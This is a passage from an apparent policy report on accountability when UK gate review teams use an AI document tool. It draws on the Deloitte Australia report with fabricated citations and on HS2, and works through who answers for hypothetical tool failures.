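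Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list and did not affect the report's substance. It didn't mention AI. It also sent corrections that replaced six citations to various pages of a nonexistent book with citations to a single real book chapter, without page numbers. If one chapter could replace all six, the text probably hadn't depended on the source. Deloitte asked the department to approve its proposed press statement, but the official declined because the statement relied on Deloitte's own assurances.

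Five days later the journalist wrote again. The report attributed a two-sentence quotation to a federal judge, whose name it misspelled, and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order had no such paragraphs, and the quoted words appeared nowhere in it. This error went beyond the footnotes. The department's staff then checked the citations line by line, marking each "Accurate" or "Review required" and adding "Unable to find" beside some of the second group.

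Deloitte disclosed the second use of AI on 2 September, in the letter to the Department of Finance. It also claimed in the letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had been "advised of the nature and cause of the errors". Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a letter of 8 September, included in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. She wrote that nobody had told the department that AI was the cause, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee.

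The corrected version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), discloses only the AI use that the department had approved, mentioning the code-analysis tool in a table of methods. A note on the second page says that Deloitte has corrected citations and the court summary, but does not mention the tools its staff had used on both. The department's web page at the time described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025)). The department replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections.

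In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". In December the Australian Financial Review reported that the partner responsible was leaving the firm, which had earlier signalled disciplinary action (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). Officials told senators that they could seek more money from Deloitte if it had breached the supplier code of conduct. The Department of Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

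Deloitte has consistently stood by its findings, which may well be right. The most important came from comparing 368 of the system's rules with the law, policy and computer code. Only 83 fully matched, and a false reference to a law book doesn't change that count. But the review's central criticism was that the department couldn't trace its decisions to their legal basis, and readers had similar trouble tracing the review's claims to sources when its references were false.

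Other governments have had similar trouble with Deloitte. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a health workforce report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies attributed to real researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, reported that Western Australia sought a refund for a universities report that contained fake references and wrong sums. Because the firm writes thousands of reports, three cases don't show how common the problem is.

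The most worrying part for a gate review is that an outside expert found the errors after the firm's reviewers and the client's officials had missed them. He could do so because the report was public and he knew the literature. Most gate reports go only to the sponsor, NISTA and a few officials, so a team can't count on somebody like Rudge reading its work. The comparison has limits, since gate reports contain few academic references and Assure Assist links to real documents. Still, a reviewer who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph about a contract takes much the same risk as the consultant who asked one to shorten a court summary.

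### Telling the sponsor and the interviewees

The department in Canberra knew about the AI tool used to read its code but not the one used to complete the footnotes. A disclosure that covers only the main tool can therefore be accurate and still omit the use that causes the problem. A useful test for what to disclose is whether the software can change what a reader will take as evidence, as it can when it completes a citation but not when it rearranges an interview timetable.

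A British team already has a good moment to tell the sponsor, when it discusses its code of conduct with them. The template, *Assurance Reviews Code of Conduct*, includes being "open and honest" and keeping the sponsor informed so that the report holds no surprises, but it doesn't mention AI. A leader could add three sentences:

*We will use Assure Assist to suggest lines of enquiry. One of us will open the source of any AI finding we rely on. We will ask you before we use AI for anything else.*

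The last sentence would have made the most difference in Australia. It also gives a reviewer with a deadline a reason to stop before pasting a paragraph into a chatbot.

The final report should also include a short statement. Under Nafizah and colleagues' checklist, evaluators tell the commissioner their plans beforehand, keep communicating during the work, and disclose in their reports which tools they used and for what. Nafizah and colleagues follow this advice in their own review, describing why they used Elicit, an AI tool for finding literature, what they asked it and how useful it was.

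An equivalent paragraph for our Gate 3 review might read:

*Assure Assist version 3 read 120 documents and suggested 60 lines of enquiry. Reviewers read 40 of the documents in full. They opened the source of every suggestion, found three to be wrong and pursued 14. They added five concerns of their own. No AI tool drafted this report or proposed its rating.*

The numbers matter because a team that hadn't done the work would have to invent them, which is a much bigger step than signing a vague assurance.

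Disclosing the tool's use can cause two problems. A sponsor who dislikes a recommendation may dismiss it as something the computer made up, and interviewees may become more guarded. The leader can manage the first problem by presenting the evidence for a recommendation before its origin. The report can describe the use of AI in general, while the register shows which recommendations began with the tool, in case the sponsor asks. The second problem is harder because some people will say less. But they would have more reason to feel misled if they found out afterwards, and that would make the next review team's work harder.

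Interviewees mainly need to know what will happen to their words. NISTA's promise that reviewers won't attribute comments to interviewees by name is less reassuring if a language model processes a transcript with everyone's name on it. At the start of each interview, the reviewer should explain whether any software is recording or summarising the conversation, who can see the result and when it will be deleted. An interviewee should be able to refuse and still take part, in which case the reviewer can take notes by hand. The simplest policy is to keep AI out of interviews and check that the meeting software isn't transcribing by default.

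It is also fair to tell interviewees that reviewers have used a tool to read the programme's papers, since some interviewees wrote those papers. They don't need to know which questions came from the tool, because that could distort their answers and the reviewer who decided to ask a question is responsible for it.

### What to keep when the papers go

NISTA requires reviewers to dispose of their papers within five working days of the final report. This keeps suppliers' prices, personal details and unfinished policy off reviewers' laptops, but it may also remove the evidence of how the team used AI. If the rule had applied to Deloitte's report, delivered on Friday 4 July 2025, the papers would have been gone by 11 July, six weeks before the journalist's first email. Deloitte could still explain in September which tools its staff had used and what they had put into them, but a British review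 team might have to rely on memory alone.

There are several ways to keep some record of what the reviewers did with the papers.

| What survives | What someone could check later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final report | The team's conclusions | Nobody can tell whether the tool missed a problem or the team ignored it |
| A minimal log of references, choices and reasons | Who read what, which leading findings the team dropped and why | It doesn't preserve the tool's exact wording or its minor findings |
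| The log and the tool's full list of findings | Also whether the tool raised a particular problem, and how highly it ranked it | The findings repeat confidential material and need the same protection as the papers |
| A sealed copy of everything, including interview notes | Almost the whole review | It creates a large, sensitive collection, and interviewees may say less |

The minimal log is probably the best default. It would contain the tool and model version, the date and settings of the run, the reading list, the register entries, the result of any spot-check and the note supporting the rating. It would contain no quotations from the programme's papers. Instead, it would list each document's title, version and digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits it. An investigator could then confirm that the annex F in the department's files is the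 one the tool read.

While Assure Assist is new, NISTA should also keep the full list of findings for a sample of reviews, with the sponsors' agreement. Otherwise the tool owner will struggle to learn what the tool misses in live use. NISTA could delete those lists after the next gate review, when a new team has seen which problems were real. It could keep the minimal log, which is much less sensitive, for as long as the programme lasts, since a supplier may take years to fail.

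A review needs to cite interviews by code rather than by name. Deloitte's report does this, using codes such as MR06 and MR19, with the records "held on file". In the department's line-by-line check, staff marked several of these references as accurate but noted that the items weren't public. The code protects the interviewee, but it is evidence only as long as somebody keeps the record it refers to. A review team that destroys its notes should first write down what each interview established, without identifying the interviewee.

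The reviewers shouldn't keep the log, because NISTA can withdraw their accreditation for holding on to review data. Morgan should give it to the assurance lead with the final report, and the lead should store it in NISTA's records, or in the department's if the department ran the review. The lead then has up to five working days to pick a few entries and ask the reviewers about them while the reviewers still have the papers. NISTA would need to confirm in its guidance that the log isn't one of the documents the team must destroy. Leaders should mention the log at the planning meeting so that no sponsor first learns of it through a freedom of information request.

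## Acting on the findings

Soon after the final report arrives, the reviewers return to their own jobs and leave the sponsor to act on the recommendations. Under NISTA's *A Briefing Note for the SRO and Programme / Project Team*, the sponsor owns the recommendations and can correct facts in the draft, but can't negotiate the colour rating.

It can be hard to tell whether a sponsor is correcting a fact or negotiating the rating. Suppose the team rated our case-management programme red because it believed the supplier's parent company had withdrawn its guarantee, and the sponsor produces a letter showing that the guarantee still stands. The letter corrects a fact, but it also removes the main reason for the rating. The sensible reading is that the sponsor supplies the letter and the team alone decides whether the programme stays red.

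### Three priorities

Each recommendation has a priority. "Critical" means the programme should act immediately. "Essential" means it should act soon, if possible by a set date or before a milestone such as signing a contract. "Recommended" means only that the programme should benefit from the advice. Reviewers should tie these recommendations to a date too, where they can.

For each blocker, reviewers explain why the programme can't resolve it, suggest whom to escalate it to and give a deadline for resolving it. Ordinary recommendations don't come with an escalation route, so a sponsor who lacks the power to carry one out has to work out the route themselves.

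### After a red rating

A red rating removes some of the sponsor's control over what happens next. The accounting officer and the Treasury are told of the rating, and projects on the central portfolio enter a procedure called Response to Red, which HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026) sets out.

The programme team first writes an action plan. NISTA's *Assurance of Action Plan Guidance* describes what happens next. A NISTA project delivery adviser checks that the plan is suitable, and within a month of the original review the assurance lead meets the programme's leaders to agree on a follow-up review. The follow-up normally lasts two days and takes place within about three months of the original review. The follow-up team is small and usually includes somebody from the original review, which helps because the original team has disposed of its papers.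 The team reports whether the programme's actions have worked and gives a new rating.

A second red rating leads to a Case Conference, where senior Treasury officials, the sponsor and the accounting officer try to understand why the project is still in trouble. They agree a recovery plan, interim funding and a date for returning to the normal approvals process. The Treasury can also recommend a reset, meaning a substantial change to the project's aims, cost or timetable.

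It isn't quite clear whether the follow-up is automatic. In its guide to preparing the report, NISTA treats a follow-up as certain after any red, but the purpose of the meeting in the first month is to agree whether one is appropriate. The procedure covers only the central portfolio, but HM Treasury and the IPA's *Supporting project and programme teams through a Red assurance outcome* offers it to smaller projects as a useful reference. If our case-management programme is one of these smaller projects, its department should decide before the review who would call a Case Conference.

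### Accept, reject, defer or escalate

A review can't compel a sponsor to do anything, but a British sponsor is less free to refuse than an Australian one. If a project doesn't meet its assurance recommendations, the Treasury may withhold funding, defer approval or cancel the project. A British sponsor who disagrees with a recommendation therefore needs reasons that will persuade the Treasury.

NISTA's forms give sponsors little room to explain why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. The template for the follow-up report, *Assurance of Action Plan (AAP)* (2025), has a column for the current status of each earlier recommendation and a box for the sponsor's comments, but no field for whether the sponsor accepted the recommendation. A status of "Not started" could mean that the sponsor rejected it, postponed it or never read it.

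The decision register can fill that gap. Suppose Morgan's team has made an essential recommendation that the department replace the guarantee before signing the contract. The parent company can withdraw the current guarantee at 30 days' notice. The sponsor can respond to the recommendation in four ways.

| Answer | Vague record | Reasoned record |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Agreed | The commercial director will obtain a guarantee for the full contract term by 28 November. I won't sign without it |
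| Reject | Not considered necessary | The supplier wants £2 million for a longer guarantee. A bank bond already covers the cost of finding a new supplier. That leaves a possible nine-month delay, which I accept. I will look at this again if the supplier's credit rating falls |
| Defer | Under review | The parent company publishes its accounts on 15 January. I will decide by 22 January, and nobody signs before then |
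| Escalate | Raised with senior colleagues | The parent company will agree only if we extend the contract, which needs Treasury approval. I asked the accounting officer on 3 November for a decision by 17 November |

A deferral needs a date and some protection in the meantime. Without both, it is an unacknowledged rejection. Deferral rarely suits a critical recommendation, because the team wants it done immediately and postponing it amounts to disagreeing with them. A rejection should state what risk remains and who accepts it. The accounting officer should see any rejection of a critical recommendation, since they are responsible to Parliament for the programme's value for money.

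Sponsors can also accept that a risk is real but deal with it in another way. NISTA wants later reviewers to check whether the risk has gone, rather than whether the programme carried out the recommendation. A sponsor who finds a cheaper remedy than the team's should be able to use it, provided the record links the remedy to the risk.

For the most serious disagreements, the sponsor of a project on the central portfolio can ask for an accounting officer assessment, a formal test of whether the project is still a proper, feasible and worthwhile use of public money. The department must publish a summary, so there is a public record of the escalation.

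### When a recommendation began with the tool

A recommendation that began as an Assure Assist finding should go through the same four choices. The reviewers should have checked it before it reaches the sponsor. If the guarantee really can lapse at 30 days' notice, the risk is the same whether Morgan or the software first noticed the clause.

Before acting on a recommendation, the sponsor may reasonably ask which document and page support it, which reviewer read that page, what the interviews added (without naming interviewees), and whether a later document changes the finding. Sponsors wanted this kind of evidence before AI arrived. *An empirical study of assurance in the UK government major projects portfolio* reports one sponsor's complaint that recommendations were ambiguous or rested on hearsay. If the team can answer only that the tool flagged the problem, the team hasn't finished its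 work and should check the recommendation or withdraw it.

The best time for a sponsor to ask about the evidence is when the team presents the draft. The reviewers dispose of their papers soon after the final report, so a sponsor who waits a month will have only the log. But action on a critical recommendation shouldn't wait for a long correspondence about evidence. The sponsor can take a reversible step at once, such as postponing the signature, while a reviewer finds the relevant page.

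The sponsor should also ask to see the reading list, which shows what the reviewers left to the tool. A report with no recommendation on data migration might mean that migration is going well, or that nobody read the migration plan.

The tool's involvement matters if somebody later discovers a fault in it. Suppose the tool owner finds in March that version 3 has been misreading dates in spreadsheets. A sponsor who rearranged a timetable in January because of a misread date needs to know. The tool owner can warn the right people only if the registers show which recommendations came from which version.

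### Answering an early-warning flag

A flag from the Early Warning System comes with no recommendations, no priority and no team leader to question. There appears to be no published procedure for responding to one. Response to Red begins when a review produces a red rating, so a forecast of red doesn't trigger it. HM Treasury says that sharing project data will support AI tools that help projects "better anticipate future or systemic blockers", but anticipating a problem is of little use unless someone has to respond to it.

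For projects on the central portfolio, the project delivery adviser is the obvious person to decide how to respond to a flag, because the adviser already follows up red ratings and should know the project. The sponsor shouldn't decide alone, because the sponsor's own optimism is one of the problems the system might detect. NISTA's data scientists can explain which figures changed the forecast, but they are less likely to know whether a jump in costs came from a failing supplier or a planned land purchase. For projects that departments look after, the departmental assurance coordinator could take the adviser's place.

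The adviser could call the sponsor within five working days and decide on a response before the next quarterly data return. Without that second deadline, a new forecast would replace the old one and nobody would ever have to make a decision. The entry in the register can be short:

*Flag received 6 July. Costs rose 9 per cent because the programme bought land early. Finance confirmed this on 10 July. No further action. Check that the October return is back on plan.*

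A two-day visit by two people, like the follow-up after a red rating, would often be a more useful response to a flag than an early review, if NISTA could arrange it sooner. NISTA needs at least 12 weeks to assemble a normal review team, so a flag in July would lead to a review in October at the earliest.

If the adviser decides not to act on a flag, at least the sponsor, the tool owner and the adviser's manager should know. The sponsor should hear of every flag anyway, the tool owner needs to find out later whether the flag was right, and the manager could review the quarter's unanswered flags together. The accounting officer might hear only if the same project is flagged twice in a row and nobody has acted. Telling the accounting officer every time would be safer in one respect, but many flags will be false alarms, and a sponsor who is criticised for each one has a reason to make the next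 data return look better than it should.

### Whether recommendations are carried out

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of British assurance recommendations that programmes carry out. The best evidence comes from *An empirical study of assurance in the UK government major projects portfolio*, which draws on a 2018 analysis of the government's database of recommendations, the review reports of five projects and interviews with people involved in two of them. Reviews then used amber-red and amber-green ratings as well as the present red, amber and green.

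In red-rated reviews, 46 per cent of recommendations were critical, compared with 4 per cent in green ones. One sponsor thought senior managers had probably taken recommendations less seriously when the project was rated amber-green than when it was rated amber-red. An important recommendation in a green report may therefore need more follow-up than the same recommendation in a red one, where the accounting officer and the Treasury are already watching.

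Some recommendations that programmes had marked "completed" or "done" came back in later reviews. Across the database, a recommendation's broad category reappeared in the next review a little under half the time. This figure may overstate how often problems persisted, because a category such as governance covers many different problems, and reviewers sometimes repeated advice to support work already under way. Still, it suggests that the number of recommendations marked "completed" is a poor measure of whether programmes have acted on the findings.

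Interviewees said that reviewers did almost no follow-up and that ignoring a recommendation had few consequences. A new review team checked only the recommendations from the previous review and left older ones to the programme's and department's own offices. Some projects rated red or amber-red never had the follow-up review they were due, which one official blamed on a lack of resources. One interviewee thought that outright refusal was uncommon and usually happened because the sponsor either disagreed with the recommendation or lacked the authority to carry it out. These cases need different records, because a sponsor who disagrees is rejecting the recommendation, while one who lacks authority should have escalated it.

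Carrying out recommendations doesn't guarantee a better programme. One of the two projects studied closely carried out most of its recommendations but didn't improve. Its directors thought the reviews had dealt with delivery when the real problem was the underlying policy. More generally, projects' ratings tended to improve during their time on the portfolio, but early ratings are often poor because the work is uncertain, so the improvement can't all be credited to the reviews. The researchers warn that they studied too few projects to generalise.

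### Warnings on HS2

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a much larger example of what can happen to warnings. The government planned a railway from London to Leeds and Manchester, but in 2023 cut it back to the first phase, between London and the West Midlands. The Department for Transport oversees HS2 Ltd, the public company building it. The upper cost estimate for this phase rose from £44.6 billion in 2020 to £82.2 billion in 2026, in 2019 prices, according to the *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026).

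James Stewart's *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025), commissioned by the Transport Secretary, found that several internal and external reviews had warned that HS2 Ltd's commercial and delivery teams were too weak. Nobody acted on the warnings, a failure Stewart called "a significant omission". When the main construction contracts ran into trouble, neither HS2 Ltd nor the Department for Transport brought in a delivery partner, an outside firm that could have strengthened the team.

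An independent panel usually gave the company one of the two middle ratings, "reasonable" or "moderate", but attached caveats, including problems that directors should resolve before approving the work. Stewart couldn't tell whether decision-makers had given these caveats enough weight. The panel held eight reviews of the main construction contracts before the company awarded them and only one afterwards, so there was little chance to check how the caveats had been handled.

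The department also had its own team of outside experts, the project representative, whose recommendations piled up unanswered. Stewart's explanation is that the company and the department didn't own the recommendations jointly, and that the department didn't press the company to carry out the ones addressed to the company. To act on a recommendation to hire more commercial staff, for example, the company would have had to recruit them and the government would quite possibly have had to approve their pay. A register would show that recommendation as accepted by one person and escalated to another, with a date for each.

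The number of reviews made things worse. At least four others overlapped with Stewart's, and he found that conflicting recommendations could bury the important messages. Using AI to find more risks may not help in this situation. HS2 already had more advice than it could absorb, and another 60 findings from a tool would have added to the backlog.

Some good warnings would have been rejected even if the reasons had been written down. In January 2020 Lord Berkeley, deputy chair of an earlier review of HS2, published a dissenting report that doubted the project's costs and the company's ability to manage it. The rest of the panel questioned his work at length and dismissed it. According to the *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector*, there were good grounds to doubt some of his methods, but he was right about the company and his cost estimates were much closer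 to the eventual figures. A useful record of the panel's decision would have named the evidence that should reopen the question, such as the first large overrun on the main contracts.

The two reviews disagree about how far the formal roles were to blame. Stewart thought the governance structure blurred accountability and needed replacing. The later review acknowledged several people had found the lines of authority unclear, but concluded that the accountability arrangements weren't deficient. Even if the later review is right, having the right senior posts didn't ensure that anyone was accountable for each recommendation. Stewart wants a new programme board to oversee the response to assurance reviews. This would help to spot a backlog, but each recommendation would still need one named person accountable for it.

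Acting on the warnings might not have rescued HS2. Both reviews also blame an over-ambitious design, political pressure to keep the project moving and contracts awarded before the design was ready. The later one notes that consultants and the company's own board missed the scale of the risk too, and that more expertise in the department wouldn't have prevented the overruns by itself.

The response to Stewart's own review has been mixed so far. In June 2025 the government accepted every recommendation, according to the Department for Transport's *Oral statement to Parliament*. The department had completed four of the 89 by September, according to a written answer by the minister Lightwood, *High Speed 2 Line* (2025). By April 2026 it had completed 31 and the rest were "on track", according to another minister, Hendy, in *Transport* (2026). Many will take time because they depend on a wider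 reset of the project, which HS2 Ltd expects to cost £153 million, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026). But Stewart had advised that people should challenge recommendations before adopting them, and because the government accepted all 89 together, it is hard to tell which ones anyone had challenged.

### Answering to Parliament after a handover

Sponsors of major projects have answered to Parliament in person since 2014, when the government revised the Osmotherly Rules, its guidance for civil servants who give evidence to select committees. Under the rules, sponsors are expected to explain the decisions and actions they took while responsible for the project.

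The Home Office's *Emergency Services Mobile Communications Programme (ESMCP) SRO appointment letter for Simon Parr* makes the sponsor accountable only for implementation, while the minister accounts for policy. If a review recommends changing the policy itself, the sponsor should therefore escalate the recommendation to the minister and record when the minister received it. A committee can then ask the sponsor whether the recommendation was passed on and ask the minister what happened to it.

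A more common difficulty is that the sponsor who accepted a recommendation has left by the time the next review team asks about it. *An empirical study of assurance in the UK government major projects portfolio* found that only about 5 per cent of projects kept the same sponsor for four years, and that the sponsor had a 50 per cent chance of changing between one review and the next. It found no evidence that these changes reduced the number of recommendations carried out, and a new sponsor sometimes brought a fresh view. But turnover does make it harder to find out why somebody rejected or postponed a recommendation.

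The outgoing sponsor should hand over a signed list of open recommendations, deferrals and accepted risks. The new sponsor could have a month to confirm or reopen each decision, and would be accountable for it from then on. The old sponsor would remain accountable for decisions they made while in post. If a sponsor decides in November to accept the risk of a nine-month delay and leaves in February, the successor should read that decision before inheriting it. NISTA's follow-up template already includes the date of the sponsor's appointment letter, so a committee could match each decision to the person in charge at the time.

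Some sponsors are still in post but have too little time. The officials who served as HS2's sponsor were also responsible for other major rail projects. The *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* recommends that nobody be SRO for two separate programmes and that an SRO spend at least half their time managing the programme. A sponsor with several programmes could sign every entry in a register without having had time to think about any of them.

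## A worked allocation for one review, and how to check it

The case in this section is hypothetical. A department wants to sign the contract for its case-management system, and Morgan's team of four has from Monday to Friday to do the Gate 3 review. The bundle has grown to 150 documents. The team will use version 3 of Assure Assist only to search them and suggest lines of enquiry.

If a document takes 40 minutes to read on average, reading all 150 would take 100 hours, or 25 hours for each reviewer before the interviews begin. Morgan decides that people will read the 30 documents on NISTA's list and 15 financial and commercial annexes. Reading those 45 takes 30 hours and leaves 105 for the tool.

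The table allocates ten decisions. It gives job titles, but the working copy would put a name beside each one.

| Decision | Accountable | Consulted | Evidence | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope:** what may the tool do at Gate 3? | Tool owner | Assurance leads, developers | Tests on digital programmes | Before the assessment meeting, 12 weeks ahead | Dated list of permitted uses |
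| **Scope:** does the tool suit this review? | Assurance lead | Tool owner, programme manager | Permitted uses, test report, expected documents | Planning meeting, two weeks ahead | Yes or no, with a reason |
| **Scope:** may the papers go in? | Sponsor | Commercial director, data protection officer | Security markings, who can see the files, deletion date | Planning meeting | List of papers allowed and withheld |
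| **Validation:** are the known errors acceptable? | Tool owner, within the chief executive's limit | Independent assurer | Problems found, missed and invented in tests | Before the assurance lead agrees to use the tool | Acceptance of version 3, with conditions and an expiry date |
| **Validation:** is this still the version we tested? | Tool owner | Model supplier, Cabinet Office | Version details, supplier's notices | Before each run | Entry in the run log |
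| **Use:** what must people read themselves? | Team leader | Reviewers, assurance lead | NISTA's list, the tool's known weaknesses | Before anyone opens the findings | Reading list with names |
| **Use:** which leading findings do we drop? | Team leader | Whoever read the source page | Source pages, reviewers' own lists | End of Monday | Register entry for each |
| **Use:** does the evidence support the report? | Team leader | Reviewers, and the sponsor on facts | Pages that people have read, interviews | Thursday evening | Half-page note behind the rating |
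| **Action:** what do we do about each recommendation? | Sponsor | Commercial director, accounting officer if rejecting a critical one | Final report and its sources | Ten working days after the report | Accept, reject, defer or escalate, with a reason |
| **Action:** who needs to know about a fault in the tool? | Tool owner | Assurance leads | Fault reports, run logs | Two working days after confirming the fault | Notice listing the reviews affected |

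Each of these people also has to answer to somebody. The tool owner would answer to NISTA's chief executive, the assurance lead to a manager at NISTA, Morgan to the assurance lead, and the sponsor to the accounting officer. The assurance lead approved the tool for this review, so has an interest in concluding that any mistake was Morgan's. If something goes wrong with the tool, someone else at NISTA should question both Morgan and the assurance lead.

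### The tool misses a supplier risk

The preferred supplier depends on one subcontractor to move old case files into the new system. In July the subcontractor gave notice that it would leave in December. The only mention of the notice is a line in the minutes of a technical working group, and Assure Assist doesn't flag it. Nobody brings it up in interviews. The team rates the programme green, the department signs, and in January the migration stops.

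If the department answers that "the review team retained oversight", Morgan takes the blame whatever the cause. An accounting officer with the table could instead ask for the test report, the list of papers and the reading list, and base their answer on what those documents contain.

| What the records show | Who answers |
|---|---|
| A reviewer had the minutes to read and missed the line | Morgan, for the report. The reviewer was responsible for the reading |
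| The tool owner had warned that the tool was weak on minutes, and Morgan still marked them "tool only" | Morgan, for ignoring a known weakness |
| Tests had shown the weakness, but the tool owner told nobody | The tool owner |
| The team asked for the minutes and the programme never supplied them | The sponsor |
| The tool had done well on minutes in good tests, and Morgan relied on the result | Nobody made a poor decision |

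In the last case, accountability is shared. The tool owner accepted that the tool would miss some serious problems, the chief executive set the limit, and Morgan left 105 documents to the tool. Each can explain their own part, but none can fairly answer for the whole failure. NISTA has to answer as an organisation for accepting an occasional miss in return for less reading, which saved about 70 hours on this review.

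The sponsor is still accountable for the programme's outcome after a green rating. People in the programme wrote those minutes and had known about the subcontractor since July, so the sponsor should also have to explain why the news never got from a working group to the top.

### A false finding reaches the report

Assure Assist reports that the supplier has never tested whether the system can recover from a disaster, and links to a test plan from March. A reviewer opens the link and sees that no test had taken place by then. A report from June, elsewhere in the bundle, shows that the supplier ran the test and passed, but nobody looks for it. The final report gives an amber rating and recommends a successful test before signature. The sponsor delays the contract for three weeks, at a cost of £300,000, until an engineer produces the June report.

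Saying that the team retained oversight doesn't show whether the check was careful or incomplete. The statement is true because a reviewer opened the link, but it would be equally true if the reviewer had also searched for later documents. The table makes Morgan accountable for whether the evidence supports the report. The note behind the rating cites only the March plan, so an investigator can see which check the team left out. Morgan is as accountable for this mistake, which began with software, as for a false statement that came from a colleague.

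The sponsor is still partly accountable because they heard the finding at Wednesday's meeting, read it in Friday's draft and could have corrected it either time. The table can't show how much of the £300,000 each party is accountable for. If the programme team had never supplied the June report, most of the fault would shift to the sponsor, but no formula determines the exact share.

This failure also shows that the table is missing a decision. NISTA lets the sponsor correct facts when the team leader presents the draft, but its briefing note for reviewers doesn't cover errors found after the final report. By then the false finding may have reached many people, because NISTA encourages sponsors to share reports with stakeholders, may send copies to the Treasury and to the government's commercial and digital specialists, and passes one to the next review team.

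An eleventh row should therefore make the assurance lead accountable for sending a correction to everyone who received the report. The lead shouldn't change the amber rating, though. Morgan's team would have to reconvene, if only for an hour's call, to decide whether the rating was still right without the false finding.

### The model changes on Wednesday

Six of the 150 documents arrive late, on Wednesday morning. A reviewer adds them and runs the whole bundle again. The supplier had replaced the language model behind Assure Assist overnight, but nothing on the screen shows this. Four of the original findings are missing from the new results, and seven new ones have appeared.

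The team can't have overseen a change it didn't know about, so the general statement is close to meaningless here. With the table, the first question is whether the tool owner checked the version before the run. If the log contains no check, the tool owner is accountable. If the tool owner suspended the tool at eight o'clock and the assurance lead forgot to tell the team, the assurance lead is accountable. If Morgan received the message and let the run go ahead, Morgan is accountable. The times on two emails and a log entry would probably show which of these happened.

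The damage depends on how the team has used the findings. Any findings that people have already checked against the source pages still stand, because the pages haven't changed. The four that disappeared should stay open too, since the fact that the new model didn't report them is no evidence that the old one was wrong. The six late documents are the weak point, because only an untested model has processed them. Reading them would take the team four hours in total, or one hour per person, which is quicker than testing the new model properly.

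The supplier made the change, but the table lists it only as a party to consult, because NISTA can't make an outside company accountable for NISTA's own decisions. NISTA can hold the supplier to account only through a contract. Auditors commonly cover this. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* is a list of questions that Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, used to examine AI systems in government. One question is whether the buyer has agreements with the supplier on logging, access and managing changes, where the supplier controls them.

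If NISTA never asked for notice of changes, the tool owner shares the blame with the supplier. But a large AI company may refuse special terms for a small customer, and then the tool owner needs another way to detect changes. It could, for example, run three old documents with known problems through the tool each morning of a review and see whether the results have changed. This wouldn't catch every change, but it might have caught this one before the reviewer started work.

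### A lighter version

Filling in the ten rows would take under five hours in this example, or about 7 per cent of the 70 reading hours that Morgan's team saved. Suppose the team drops 15 leading findings and spends five minutes recording each. The reading list takes half an hour and the note behind the rating takes 45 minutes. The assurance lead and the sponsor each spend half an hour on their decisions before the review, and the sponsor later spends ten minutes on each of seven recommendations. Checking the findings takes longer, but a careful team would do that anyway.

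Two of the tool owner's decisions, on permitted uses and acceptable errors, also apply to every Gate 3 review until they expire. Auditors of company accounts divide their paperwork in a similar way. Under *AI in audit* (2025), guidance from the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the file for each audit must document the AI tools used but need not repeat everything the firm has recorded about how it developed and runs them. Morgan's file could likewise cite "version 3, accepted on 2 September" and leave the test report with the tool owner.

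Even so, ten rows would be far too many for some reviews. For example, a department might be moving 60 staff to another office. Two reviewers read all 20 documents themselves and use the tool only to find a page again, such as the one with the date the lease ends. A wrong answer would waste a few minutes of their time, so three decisions are enough for this review.

| Decision | Accountable | Record |
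|---|---|---|
| May reviewers use the tool to search papers they have read? | Tool owner | A standing permission, renewed each year |
| May these papers go into it? | Sponsor | One line in the notes of the planning meeting |
| Did people read everything themselves? | Team leader | One sentence in the report |

The National Audit Office plans to scrutinise its own higher-risk uses of AI more closely, while letting low-risk uses that save staff time spread faster within set limits (*The NAO's AI Strategy*, 2026). A separate board will review the riskier and more unusual uses.

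It is hard to notice when a low-risk use of the tool stops being low-risk. If the two reviewers skip a document because the tool found nothing in it, or paste the tool's wording into their report, they need the longer table. The team leader should decide when that applies, because nobody else is likely to notice the change.

### How an audit committee could check it

Most public bodies have an audit and risk assurance committee, which advises the accounting officer on how well the organisation manages its risks. The Treasury's committee could examine the tool, since NISTA is part of the Treasury, and the department's committee could examine what its sponsor did. Neither would normally see the whole table, so one would have to ask the other for the missing part.

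In its May 2026 guide for these committees, the National Audit Office provides questions but leaves members to work out what counts as a good answer. The table pairs some of these questions, shortened, with evidence our review could offer.

| What the committee could ask | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Is accountability clear, including for AI inside other companies' products? | The tool owner's signed acceptance of the job; the supplier's duty to give notice of changes |
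| Who is accountable for protecting sensitive data? | The sponsor's list of permitted papers; proof that the system deleted them |
| How will people decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot? | An error limit set before testing; a dated decision to end the trial |
| Is there a planned and properly resourced testing regime? | The test report, the independent assurer's comments and a budget for retesting |
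| Has the organisation documented its risk appetite, its rules on acceptable use and how it will trace what happened? | The list of permitted uses; one finding traced from the tool to the report |
| Is anyone managing the risk of relying too much on automation? | The reading list; reviewers' own concerns, dated before they saw the tool's |

The National Audit Office lists human oversight and clear accountability for AI outcomes as separate safeguards, so a department that can demonstrate only human oversight has not yet shown who is accountable for those outcomes.

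It is also sceptical about time savings, because making individual tasks faster doesn't necessarily save an organisation much overall. A committee might ask what happened to the 70 hours. If the team spent them on longer interviews, the tool may have improved the review. If NISTA responded by cutting preparation time, the next team leader will find it harder to read anything the tool missed.

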